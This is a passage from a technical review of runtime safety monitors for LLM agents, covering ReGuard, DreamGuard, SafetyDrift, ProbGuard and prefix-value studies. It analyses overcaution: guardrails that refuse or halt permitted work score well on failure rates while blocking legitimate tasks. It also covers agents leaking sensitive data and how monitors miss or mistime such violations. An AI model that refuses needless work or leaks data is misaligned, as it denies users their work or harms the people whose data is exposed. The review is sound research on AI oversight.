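The car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. If the car is heading straight for the edge of the road, it needs 12 metres to turn parallel to the edge, so V is its distance from the edge minus 12. Suppose the car is 15 metres away and the agent chooses "straight". Half a second later the car is 10 metres from the edge and V is −2. The car is still undamaged, but it is doomed because it no longer has room to turn.

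A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a collision allows this move. It also allows the next one, which brings the car to 5 metres, and blocks only the third, which would reach the edge. With a correct Q, ReGuard's rule would block the first "straight" because that action's value is 10 − 12 = −2. The same delay occurs in the shopping cart example. No removal puts anything over budget, so a one-step monitor would block only the click on "checkout", two removals too late.

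Pandya and colleagues tested this by retraining LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, on 200,000 driving examples labelled by whether the next state was a failure. They combined it with a recovery policy trained on the privileged controller's choices. This policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, a higher rate than ReGuard's. When it took over only after LlamaGuard predicted a failure, it hardly improved the success rate, because by then it was too late to avoid the failure. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents it protected, although its training used only the smallest of the three models.

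The researchers attribute this to training the monitor and the recovery policy together, so that the monitor intervenes while its own policy can still help. This makes sense in principle, but the experiment mainly shows the value of looking ahead. It did not test ReGuard's monitor with a separately trained recovery policy, and that combination might have done just as well.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of monitor for software agents. One score estimates whether the proposed tool call is itself harmful, and another whether the run is heading towards harm, for instance when an agent moves an internal file into a folder that it will later share publicly. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risk builds up over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Six other guardrails did so in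 16.1% to 87.1% of unsafe runs. A guardrail can also give early warnings by raising the alarm all the time, so false alarms matter too. GuardAgent reached 87.1% but flagged two thirds of the safe runs, whereas DreamGuard flagged 3.7%. The percentages suggest that the test contained only about 30 unsafe runs.

On a second benchmark, where most harm is immediate, DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Removing its longer-range score lowered this to 25.8% and raised false alarms on safe runs from 9.8% to 24.9%. DreamGuard's warnings are useful, but they don't identify doomed states, because it learns from recorded runs in which steps are labelled riskier the closer they come before a harmful action. These labels record that harm followed, but don't show whether it had already become unavoidable.

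### When refusing is the failure

Most guardrails respond to danger by refusing to act. This is reasonable if halting is always safe, as Baheri and Wei assume, but halting is not safe for a car without brakes. In the driving test, LlamaGuard on its own had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents. Doing nothing can also fail in the shopping task, where removals are limited and an agent that does nothing until checkout buys the whole cart.

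A failure rate alone can therefore make a useless guardrail look excellent. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the consequences of each tool call, and blocked calls with risky predictions. When they deliberately reversed the content of the predictions, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

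A guardrail can also leave the recovery to the agent. *Tri-Guard*, the model in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), sends feedback so that the agent can revise its plan. This is more flexible than a fixed recovery policy, but it works only if the agent can find a safe plan and still has time to carry it out.

In ReGuard's third task, a second language model plays a human driver, and ReGuard can only give advice. When ReGuard warned the driver about risky choices, failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a simulated driver who does the opposite of the advice unless it sounds urgent, they fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so the task tests when to warn and how to phrase the warning, not whether ReGuard can find the safe action. The results also show that the safe set depends on who carries out the action.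 A state from which ReGuard could steer to safety may be doomed if the driver ignores its advice.

### Do newer models notice?

ReGuard's tests include no newer models, but two papers from November 2026 test more recent ones on related questions. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026), an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can make the necessary change impossible. An exact solver finds the best play in each of 60 such worlds, which identifies the reads that do this.

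Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna play optimally when reading has no such effect. When it does, they and the older GPT-4o-mini read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of the games. DeepSeek Flash rarely did. After reading it, the three newer models almost always gave up the change or said that it would fail. They recognised the doomed state once they were in it but had not checked for it beforehand. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes, and the same reminder on every record removed most of them. That suggests a lightweight monitor that prompts the agent before each step to say what the step would rule out. The puzzle is artificial, but it suggests that a shield that allows every "read" as harmless could let an agent enter a doomed state.

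Zhao and colleagues tested how well models including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash predict an agent's future violations. Several were much worse at spotting violations beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most steps are harmless, so "no risk" is usually the right answer. The models were asked to predict what happened later in a recorded run, so their forecasts are closer to a policy-relative point of no return than to ReGuard's value.

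Predictions also didn't reliably improve decisions. In office-type tasks, a compulsory check before each action raised the safety scores of all four agents tested by 3 to 10 points, but used about six times as many tokens. In household tasks, Gemini completed more tasks safely with the check, while the other three agents completed slightly or clearly fewer. The researchers also replaced the prediction with a sandbox trial of the action, but this is still a one-step monitor, however accurate, and violations occurred later in the run.

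### What ReGuard needs

To learn what leads to failure, ReGuard has to fail many times in a simulator that measures each outcome. That is easy for a toy car or a cart. For an agent with access to a company's systems, somebody would have to build a copy of those systems that responds realistically to deletions, emails and payments. If the copy restored every deleted database, for example, ReGuard would learn that deletions are harmless. Pandya and colleagues call building such a copy an open challenge.

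Training also fixes the definition of failure. If the shopping budget changes from $50 to $30, the correct V falls by 20, and the $469.89 cart becomes doomed from the start. A new rule such as "keep the medicine" changes which items the agent may remove, and there is no simple way to correct V for that. Tabbara and colleagues address this for simulated robot arms with a filter that takes the rule as a written instruction. The filter reduced violations, but it transferred only partly to rules it was not trained on, although these were of familiar kinds.

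A further problem lies in the equation itself. In the database migration and in the games against a disturbance, the environment could choose the worst outcome. ReGuard's equation averages over outcomes instead, and this changes what the sign of a value means. Suppose the shop adds a shipping fee at checkout that the agent can't see in advance:

| Cart | Shipping fee | Margins with a $50 budget | Average | Chance of failure |
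|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $5 (90%) or $70 (10%) | +5 or −60 | −1.5 | 10% |
| $20 | $0 (50%) or $40 (50%) | +30 or −10 | +10 | 50% |

ReGuard's rule would reject the first cart and accept the second, although the second is five times as likely to exceed the budget. If the agent can no longer change the carts, both meet the definition of a doomed state, because neither is guaranteed to stay within the budget. The average mixes how likely a failure is with how large it is, so neither can be determined from its sign.

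In the driving and shopping tests, each action had only one possible result, so the averaging made no difference. It would matter for most software agents, because the results of their actions depend on other people and on services that sometimes fail. Pandya and colleagues point out that a worst-case version of the value function exists for agents that are uncertain about the true state. Using it would restore the meaning of a negative value, but it would require listing everything that might happen, which learning from text was supposed to avoid.

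## Can the risk be forecast from an agent's past runs?

ReGuard needed many failures in a simulator to learn to recognise doomed states. Most companies that use agents have no such simulator, but they have logs of earlier runs. If most runs that reached a certain situation ended in a violation, the next run to reach it probably will too. Two systems, SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, use this idea to produce forecasts that a monitor can look up at every step.

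### Five risk levels

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) collected 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. After each step, a program records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five risk levels. For example, an agent that reads sensitive customer records moves from "safe" to "mild", and if it then emails an outsider, it moves to "violated".

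The levels form an *absorbing Markov chain*, in which a run moves at random between levels with probabilities that depend only on its current level. The "violated" level is absorbing, meaning that a run never leaves it, because a leak can't be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities by counting 2,375 moves in 285 of the runs, and kept the other 72 for testing. The table gives the chance of each next level in per cent.

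| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54 | 32 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81 | 12 | 7 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 7 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The calculation for Markov decision processes described earlier also gives the probability v_k(s) of a violation within k steps from level s. It no longer needs a choice of action, because the agent's habits are already part of the probabilities:

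v_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · v_{k−1}(s′)

From "mild", the risk is 13% within one step. Within two steps it is 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or 23.5%, because the agent may violate at once, stay at "mild" and then violate, or pass through "elevated". Three more rounds give 32%, 39% and 45%. (The paper gives 46.3%, presumably from unrounded probabilities.)

From "elevated" or "critical", the chance of a violation is 7% at every step, so the five-step risk is 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30%. In this table, an agent at "mild" has a higher risk than one at "critical". Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that "mild" occurs mostly in types of task where violations are common, while "critical" occurs in all types, so they also fitted a separate chain to each type.

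### What "no return" means here

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a point of no return if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. No level in the pooled table comes close to that threshold, but two levels exceed it in one type of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
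| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from every level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from every level |

These figures describe how this agent usually behaves. An agent at "elevated" could still stop, ask for permission or leave the sensitive data out of its email. The level is therefore a policy-relative point of no return. It is coarse because it pools every run that reached the same level, whereas Shen and colleagues get their prefix values by restarting the agent at one particular step.

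The location of the point of no return also depends on the five-step horizon. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, so the risk over a whole run was already close to 100% before the agent did anything. Reaching "mild" or "elevated" meant that a violation was imminent, but it did not make one more likely over the whole run. In such tasks, the 85% rule identifies when a violation is near rather than when the run went wrong.

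### Why the model predicts that every agent will violate

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from how they built the chain, in which "violated" is the only end state and every other level can lead to it. An agent at "critical" avoids a violation for n more steps with probability 0.93ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

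The standard calculation gives the same answer. Let Q be the table without the "violated" row and column, and let R be the column of probabilities of moving to "violated". The fundamental matrix, N = (I − Q)⁻¹, gives the average number of steps the system spends in each state before it reaches an end state, and NR gives the probability of eventually ending in a violation. An agent at "critical" spends an average of 1/0.07, or about 14.3, steps there, each with a 7% chance of a violation, so its probability of eventually ending in a violation is (1/0.07) × 0.07 = 1.

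Real agents finish their tasks and stop. In 171 of the 357 runs, the agent did so without a violation. The table implies an average of 14 steps from "safe" to a violation, but the recorded runs averaged only 8.3 steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the prediction applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and they use the five-step risk for their monitor. Even that figure assumes the run lasts another five steps.

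*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids the problem by giving its chains two end states, success and failure. If an agent at "critical" had a 7% chance of finishing safely at each step, in addition to its 7% chance of a violation, N would be 1/0.14, or 7.1 steps, and the probability of eventual violation would be 7.1 × 0.07, or 50%. With a 21% chance of finishing safely, the probability of eventual violation would be 25%. The probability of success within d steps is the starting state's entry in (I − Qᵈ)NR, where R now holds the probabilities of moving to success in one step.

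### Labels that ignore the email

The labels may also exaggerate how often violations happen, because the rules depend on which tools an agent used and which files it read, but not on what it wrote. If an agent reads customer records and emails a summary with all personal details removed, the run still counts as a violation. Tasks such as client correspondence usually require the agent to send something, so reading one sensitive file and then doing the job properly may be enough to count as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this could inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

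The rules can flag a leak even when no data have left. They track the most powerful tool used so far and count any irreversible action as a violation once the agent has read sensitive data and used the network. An agent that looks up a web page, reads a sensitive file and then permanently deletes a temporary file meets all three conditions.

### Does the monitor do more than recognise the type of task?

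On the 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of safe runs.

A much simpler rule, flagging every data-handling and communication run and no others, does as well as the monitor. Based on the table of task types, this rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The test set has 38 violating and 34 safe runs, chosen to preserve the proportions of task types and violations. If it preserved them exactly, the rule would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same rates as the monitor.

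This is a calculation from the published table rather than an experiment, but the risk estimates support the same conclusion. The monitor works best with a threshold of about 40% to 50%. At every level, the five-step risk is above that threshold in data handling and far below it in the two technical types. The threshold therefore separates types of task much better than levels within a type. A version of the monitor that also used the previous level produced identical results, as one would expect if the results depended mainly on the type of task.

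The risk level does help time the alarm. A rule based on the type of task would raise the alarm before the agent had done anything, which is less useful. The monitor typically raises it when the agent reaches "mild", so the agent can do the harmless early work alone and a supervisor knows when to look. To show that the levels also help predict which runs will end in a violation, the monitor would have to distinguish the 80 violating data-handling runs from the 20 safe ones, because nearly all runs within each of the other three task types have the same outcome.

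The comparison with the language-model judge is also weaker evidence for the monitor than it looks. The monitor was given the type of task and how often each type had led to violations, while the judge was given only the action. The monitor also tracks the same facts that determine the labels. The judge could correctly approve an email with no personal details in it and still be scored as missing a violation.

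High failure rates can make other monitors look good too. *Automata from Agent Traces* describes one that stops coding agents about a third of the way through a run. Its F1 score is 0.904, but flagging every run would score 0.914 because 84.3% of the runs fail. The paper therefore also reports the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Flagging every run gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the paper's features score 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run.

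### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), originally called Pro2Guard, learns a similar chain but lets an expert choose the states. In the main example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates define the states: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up.

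ProbGuard then counts moves in recorded runs to estimate how likely each one is. In the example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turns it on at the next step with probability 31/184, or 17%. The expert also lists which moves are possible, and ProbGuard adds one to the count of each, so a possible move that never occurred in the logs gets a small probability instead of zero. For a rule with a deadline, such as "start within ten seconds once the light is green and the road is clear", ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. If the countdown runs out, the system enters an absorbing violation state.

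While the agent works, a model checker computes the probability that the chain never reaches an unsafe state from the current one. If that probability is 86% and the operator requires 90%, ProbGuard intervenes. It can halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the dangerous move.

Wang and colleagues also calculate how many runs a reliable forecast needs. For the driving tests, ProbGuard would need between 185 and 1,016 runs to come within ten percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence. For the household tests, a stronger guarantee that covers many properties at once would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiments used 30 runs per scenario or task, so no guarantee applies to their results. Wang and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data. Even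 with enough runs, the guarantee would hold only if the predicates capture everything relevant, and only for the agent that produced the logs, whereas Baheri and Wei's certificates cover any agent that obeys the shield.

### Warnings on the road

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, ProbGuard always gave a warning beforehand. It warns when the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold in the table.

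| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The 15.84-second warning without false alarms is the best of seven results. In three scenarios, that threshold gave less than a second of warning, too little for a typical human supervisor to take over. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also flagged every safe run.

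The false alarms suggest that the probabilities are too pessimistic for ordinary driving. At the 50% threshold, ProbGuard put the chance of staying safe below 50% at some point in three quarters of the runs that stayed safe. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the strict threshold and errors in the learned chain. They also learned the chain from scenarios chosen for leading to violations, so it may overestimate how common violations are.

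### Warnings in the household

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, it behaved unsafely in 40.63% of runs and completed the task in 59.38%. With warnings in the prompt at a threshold of 90%, unsafe behaviour fell to 14.07%, a relative drop of 65.37%, and completion fell to 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original rate.

Halting worked much less well. At the same threshold it cut unsafe runs to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. Without a monitor, the unsafe and success rates add up to 100%, so apparently every run was either unsafe or a success. If so, halting prevented unsafe behaviour in 38% of runs but stopped another 49% that would have succeeded, losing 1.3 successes for each unsafe run prevented. Halting runs at random would lose about 1.5. At the most lenient threshold the ratio was 0.9, which is better but still shows that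 the forecast only weakly separated dangerous runs from harmless ones.

With warnings, the agent lost only 0.44 successes for each unsafe run prevented. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the agent's response to being reminded of the rule, rather than from the accuracy of the forecast. Giving the same reminder at random moments would help separate the two effects.

ProbGuard also depends on good predicates. *Automata from Agent Traces* tested a reimplementation of ProbGuard on logs from coding and customer-service agents, for which nobody had written predicates. The reimplementation used the type of each action as the state and tried to predict whether the task would fail. Even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.72. The paper's own features, which also include things like message lengths and error rates, achieved 0.70 to 0.94 on the same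 data.

### When another model takes over

A forecast learned from logs depends on the agent continuing to behave as it did in them. Replacing the language model can change that behavior. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained a monitor on successful runs of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to one based on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same kinds of tasks and tools. The monitor's AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on runs by the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

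Other forecasts lose less accuracy when the agent's model changes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, a predictor trained on runs from one of four models had an average AUROC of 0.786 when applied to another, compared with 0.877 on the model it was trained on. A single state machine built from all four models' runs also covered every run by each model. The tools and the task seem to determine which sequences of actions are possible, while the model affects how often each occurs. Dubey's monitor relies on finer details, such as the wording of the output, the model's uncertainty about each token and response times, and these probably vary more between models.

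Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of their tasks with Claude Haiku and found almost the same chance of moving from "mild" to "violated" as with Sonnet (11.6% compared with 11.9%). They had only 19 Haiku runs, and both models come from the same company.

A check that doesn't depend on past behaviour needs no recalibration. Dubey also wrote a program that uses the results an agent's tools returned to recalculate the total the agent reported, and checks whether the agent made every required call. Applied unchanged to the Llama agent, the program caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms in ten healthy runs. But it only finds errors that have already happened, so it complements a forecast rather than replacing it.

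### When the tools change

A forecast can go out of date when the agent gets a new tool, or when its actions get a new delay or a longer undo window. Suppose a company delays outgoing emails so that staff can cancel them, and this lowers the chance of going straight from "mild" to "violated" from 13% to 3%. If the agent stays at "mild" in the other 10% of cases, the five-step risk falls from 45% to 18%, and a monitor that still uses the old table will raise too many alarms. If the company instead gives the agent a tool that publishes files with one call, the old table will underestimate the risk.

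*Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula for estimating the effect of a small change without rerunning the agent. If the change adds εΔ to the table Q and leaves the chances of moving directly to success as they were, the probability of eventual success changes by approximately

ε · N Δ N R

evaluated at the starting state. The first N counts how often the agent reaches the changed part, and NR gives the probability of success from wherever the change sends it. The formula requires somebody to know Δ, however, and old logs cannot reveal how an agent will use a tool it has never had.

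The same paper recommends testing a chain before relying on it. One test, like Baheri and Wei's, checks whether the previous state still matters once the current one is known, and another compares predicted and actual times to success. On 15 simulated sets of runs where the previous state did matter, the first test rejected the chain every time and the second never did. SafetyDrift's chain fails the first kind of test, since also knowing the previous level raises the accuracy of predicting the next one from 75.3% to 81.6%. A likely reason is that the pooled chain ignores the type of task, which earlier levels partly indicate.

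### When the monitor changes the agent

If a monitor's warning leads someone to prevent the failure it forecast, the forecast turns out wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term in its title for predictions that influence the outcome they predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of a system that warns schools which students may drop out. If the schools then help those students, fewer of them drop out and the warnings look mistaken.

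Retraining a monitor on new logs can make its forecasts worse. Suppose a monitor halts every communication run that reaches "mild". The new logs then contain no violations after "mild", so a chain fitted to them gives that level a risk of zero. The retrained monitor no longer halts these runs, and the violations return. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this loop, in which fitting a model alternates with a shift in the data caused by using it. One remedy is to count a halted run only up to the moment of the halt, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does with runs that end early for any reason. But if the monitor halts every run at "mild", there is no data on what follows, so the operator has to let some runs continue in a sandbox.

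ProbGuard avoids this loop because it keeps the chain it learned before deployment. However, after the first warning, the agent's prompt contains text that appeared in none of the logged runs, while the next forecast still describes an agent that has received no warning. SafetyDrift's reported results come from recorded runs, so they don't show whether an alarm would have prevented a failure.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how much harm an accurate monitor can do. They trained a small language model to predict whether an agent's run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64% of tasks without these interventions and 35%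 to 39% with them. The success rates of two other agents fell much less or stayed about the same.

The result depends on three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without interventions, r the share of those failures that the interventions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

p · r − (1 − p) · d

Interventions raise the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the fraction of runs that would fail without intervention, r is the fraction of those runs that an intervention rescues, and d is the fraction of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail. When most runs would succeed anyway, even a small d can outweigh the recoveries. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents seldom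 recovered after an intervention.

They suggest running about 50 tasks with and without the monitor before deploying it. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at 12% and d at 56%. At those values of r and d, interventions should help if more than 82% of tasks fail, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Because the agent succeeded so rarely, 50 tasks give only a rough estimate of d, and r would be just as hard to estimate for an agent that rarely fails.

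## Where in a failed run was the task lost?

SafetyDrift and ProbGuard pool many runs, whereas *Executable Prefix Values* (Shen et al., October 2026) measures how a coding agent's chance of success changes within a single failed run. It uses restarts to estimate the *prefix value* V(hₜ), the probability that the agent succeeds if it resumes after step t with its history hₜ and its remaining step budget.

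### Rebuilding the middle of a run

The main agent, which uses the language model Qwen3.6-27B, works in a container, an isolated copy of a computer with no network connection. To rebuild step 20, a program starts a fresh container and repeats the agent's first 20 commands, checking after each one that the output and changed files match the recording. The agent then receives the recorded transcript and continues with new random choices, and the benchmark's tests check whether its fix works.

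The researchers could not rebuild about a quarter of the runs, usually because a command had printed something random, so they dropped those runs. Work that affects people or services outside the container would be much harder to rebuild, so the method suits tasks whose effects are easy to undo.

Most tasks are of little use for finding where a run went wrong. If the agent always fails a task, it has no chance of success to lose, and if it nearly always succeeds, a failure is a rare accident. Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. They studied 47 failed runs on these tasks and resumed them 15,576 times in total, about 331 times per run.

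The program first resumes the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. If V falls by at least 25 percentage points between two tested steps, it tests the steps between them and raises the number of attempts to 32 on both sides of the largest fall.

### The value drop and the decisive step

The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

A failed run ends with V at zero, so the drops in V add up to the agent's initial chance of success. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop.

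In one run, the agent had to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5 it read the relevant part of the code, and 9 of 32 attempts from there succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different part, thinking the spacing must be handled there, and none of 32 attempts from there succeeded. The agent had settled on a wrong explanation, though the search itself was harmless.

The size of a drop also depends on how often the agent makes the mistake. Suppose an agent choosing between two fixes picks the wrong one 90% of the time. V is 10% before the choice and zero after the wrong one, so the drop is only 10 points, even though that choice alone causes the failure. If the agent always picked the wrong fix, V would already be zero before the choice and wouldn't drop. A programmer trying to find the mistake may therefore need to look at a different step than a program deciding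 whether to let the agent continue.

### Certifying a point of no return

A few failures in a row do not prove that V is low. Shen and colleagues use the Wilson bound, a standard upper limit on a probability estimated from n attempts. If a share p of them succeeded, the limit is

( p + z²/2n + z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With no successes this simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 24 failures in a row it is 2.706/26.706, or about 0.10, which is below the researchers' threshold of 0.15. One success in 24 attempts raises the limit to about 0.17, so the step does not pass. (The paper gives 0.19 for this case, which doesn't match its formula but leads to the same decision.) The *certified point of no return* is the earliest step the program finds from which the limit stays at or below 0.15. It checks only some of the later steps, and the 95% applies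 to each check separately.

The certificate leaves room for a real chance of success. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail 24 times in a row about once in 12 such tests. Lower thresholds quickly become expensive:

| Chance of success to rule out | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|
| Above 15% | 16 |
| Above 1% | 268 |
| Above 0.1% | About 2,700 |

An exact calculation for the last row gives about 3,000. Certifying a single step at that level would take about eight times as many attempts as Shen and colleagues used for a whole run. The same numbers apply to rare harms. Showing that an agent resumed from a given step leaks a file less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 2,700 attempts without a leak.

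No matter how many attempts it is based on, the certificate marks only a policy-relative point of no return, specific to one agent and one step budget. It also concerns task failure, not harm. An agent may submit a useless fix that does no damage, or leak a password while solving the task.

### How the 47 runs failed

The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit, and it was usually a read. The point of no return followed a median of six steps later, but the gap differed between two groups of runs. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success, and the median gap was two steps. In the other 30, the loss was gradual and the median gap was 13 steps. In one run on SymPy, an algebra library, six of eight attempts from step 5 succeeded, but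 the agent's chances then declined over about twenty steps as it pursued a wrong idea about the bug.

In four runs the certified point comes before the decisive step, so the largest drop in the chance of success occurred when that chance was already low. In two of these runs, the certified point is step 0. One of the two concerns a bug in Django, a web framework. The agent had solved it in two of its first eight attempts, but failed all 24 times when the researchers later reran the task from the beginning. The two early successes were probably luck, and the task was too hard for this agent.

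The exact decisive step is uncertain too. Even with 32 attempts on each side of a drop, each estimate has a standard error of about eight percentage points. When Shen and colleagues simulated the whole procedure on their measured curves, it picked the right step in only 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. They consider the point of no return more robust, because certifying it does not require ranking neighbouring drops.

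### Fewer steps left, and a weaker agent

V falls partly because the agent is running out of steps. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the first round of tests on ten runs, giving the agent all 100 steps each time. The decisive step moved later in four runs, including two where it moved to the very end, and did not move earlier in any run. The effect is largest for runs that had originally reached the step limit: 62% of attempts resumed from these runs ran out of steps, compared with 6% for the other runs. One run has its point of no return at step 99 of 100, which probably means only that the agent had almost no steps left.

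A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, solved 34% of its first attempts, compared with 68% for the main agent. The researchers resumed 60 of its failed runs a total of 20,720 times. The pattern looks similar to the main agent's, with 20 sudden losses, 40 gradual ones and a median decisive step 27% of the way through. But 58% of the resumed attempts ran out of steps, and when resumed attempts were given the full step budget, the decisive step came later in all ten runs tested. For this agent, a "lost" task was therefore mostly one it could no longer solve in the steps remaining. Both agents use models from the same family and the same surrounding program, so other agents may fail differently.

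### Is it better to start again?

If V measures the agent's prospects, it should show when starting again is better than continuing. In 30 of the 47 runs, Shen and colleagues found a step at which a fresh start with the remaining budget looked at least ten percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then made eight fresh attempts for each of these runs, and 39% of the attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

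In 13 of the 30 runs that step was step 0, where continuing and restarting are the same thing, so any apparent advantage from restarting was chance. In the paper's results for individual runs, fresh attempts for those 13 succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as the 27% estimated for continuing. For the other 17 runs the figures were 49% and 25%, so the advantage is larger where restarting changes something. The gap may still be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked steps where the estimate for continuing was low.

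They also calculated that, across successful and failed runs of the same tasks, restarting at the measured steps would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas restarting wherever an AI judge saw a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. This comparison favours the measured steps because it assumes that a program using them would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, but counts such interruptions against the judges. The measured steps are also known only after hundreds of attempts, so the result does not show whether anyone could recognise them during a run.

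### What judges mark instead

In most research on failed runs, a person or a language model reads the transcript and marks the step where the run went wrong, without restarting the run. Shen and colleagues gave their 47 runs to four AI judges and asked them to find the earliest error, using instructions from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). A human programmer marked 30 of the runs. The table compares the marked steps with the measured ones.

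| Judge | Before the decisive step | On it | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | "No mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Human (30 runs) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Of the AI judges' 162 labels, 43 fall after the point of no return, when this agent's chance of success was already low. Only seven fall on the decisive step or, where the tests could not separate neighbouring steps, in the short interval that contains it. In the Matplotlib run, the agent's chance of success was close to zero from step 6 onward. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong explanation in full, and OpenAI o3 marked step 49, a test run that passed.

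For two thirds of the labels, V did not drop at the marked step, but those steps may still have been harmful. The researchers made as few as 16 attempts on each side of a label, enough to detect a drop of about 30 points but not a small one. A mistake also causes little or no drop if it is habitual or if it comes after the point of no return, when there is hardly any value left to lose. The labels are still better than random guesses, since the steps marked by the two GPT-6 judges, together with their immediate neighbours, account on average for 16% of the lost value, compared with 4% for a random step.

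### What "unrecoverable" means to an annotator

Who&When, the best-known collection of labelled failures, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents and names the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue that some of its labels mark errors that did not cause the failure. In one run, the label marks step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not open some documents. The team recovered by switching to an agent that reads files, and the run failed only later, after an agent invented a file path.

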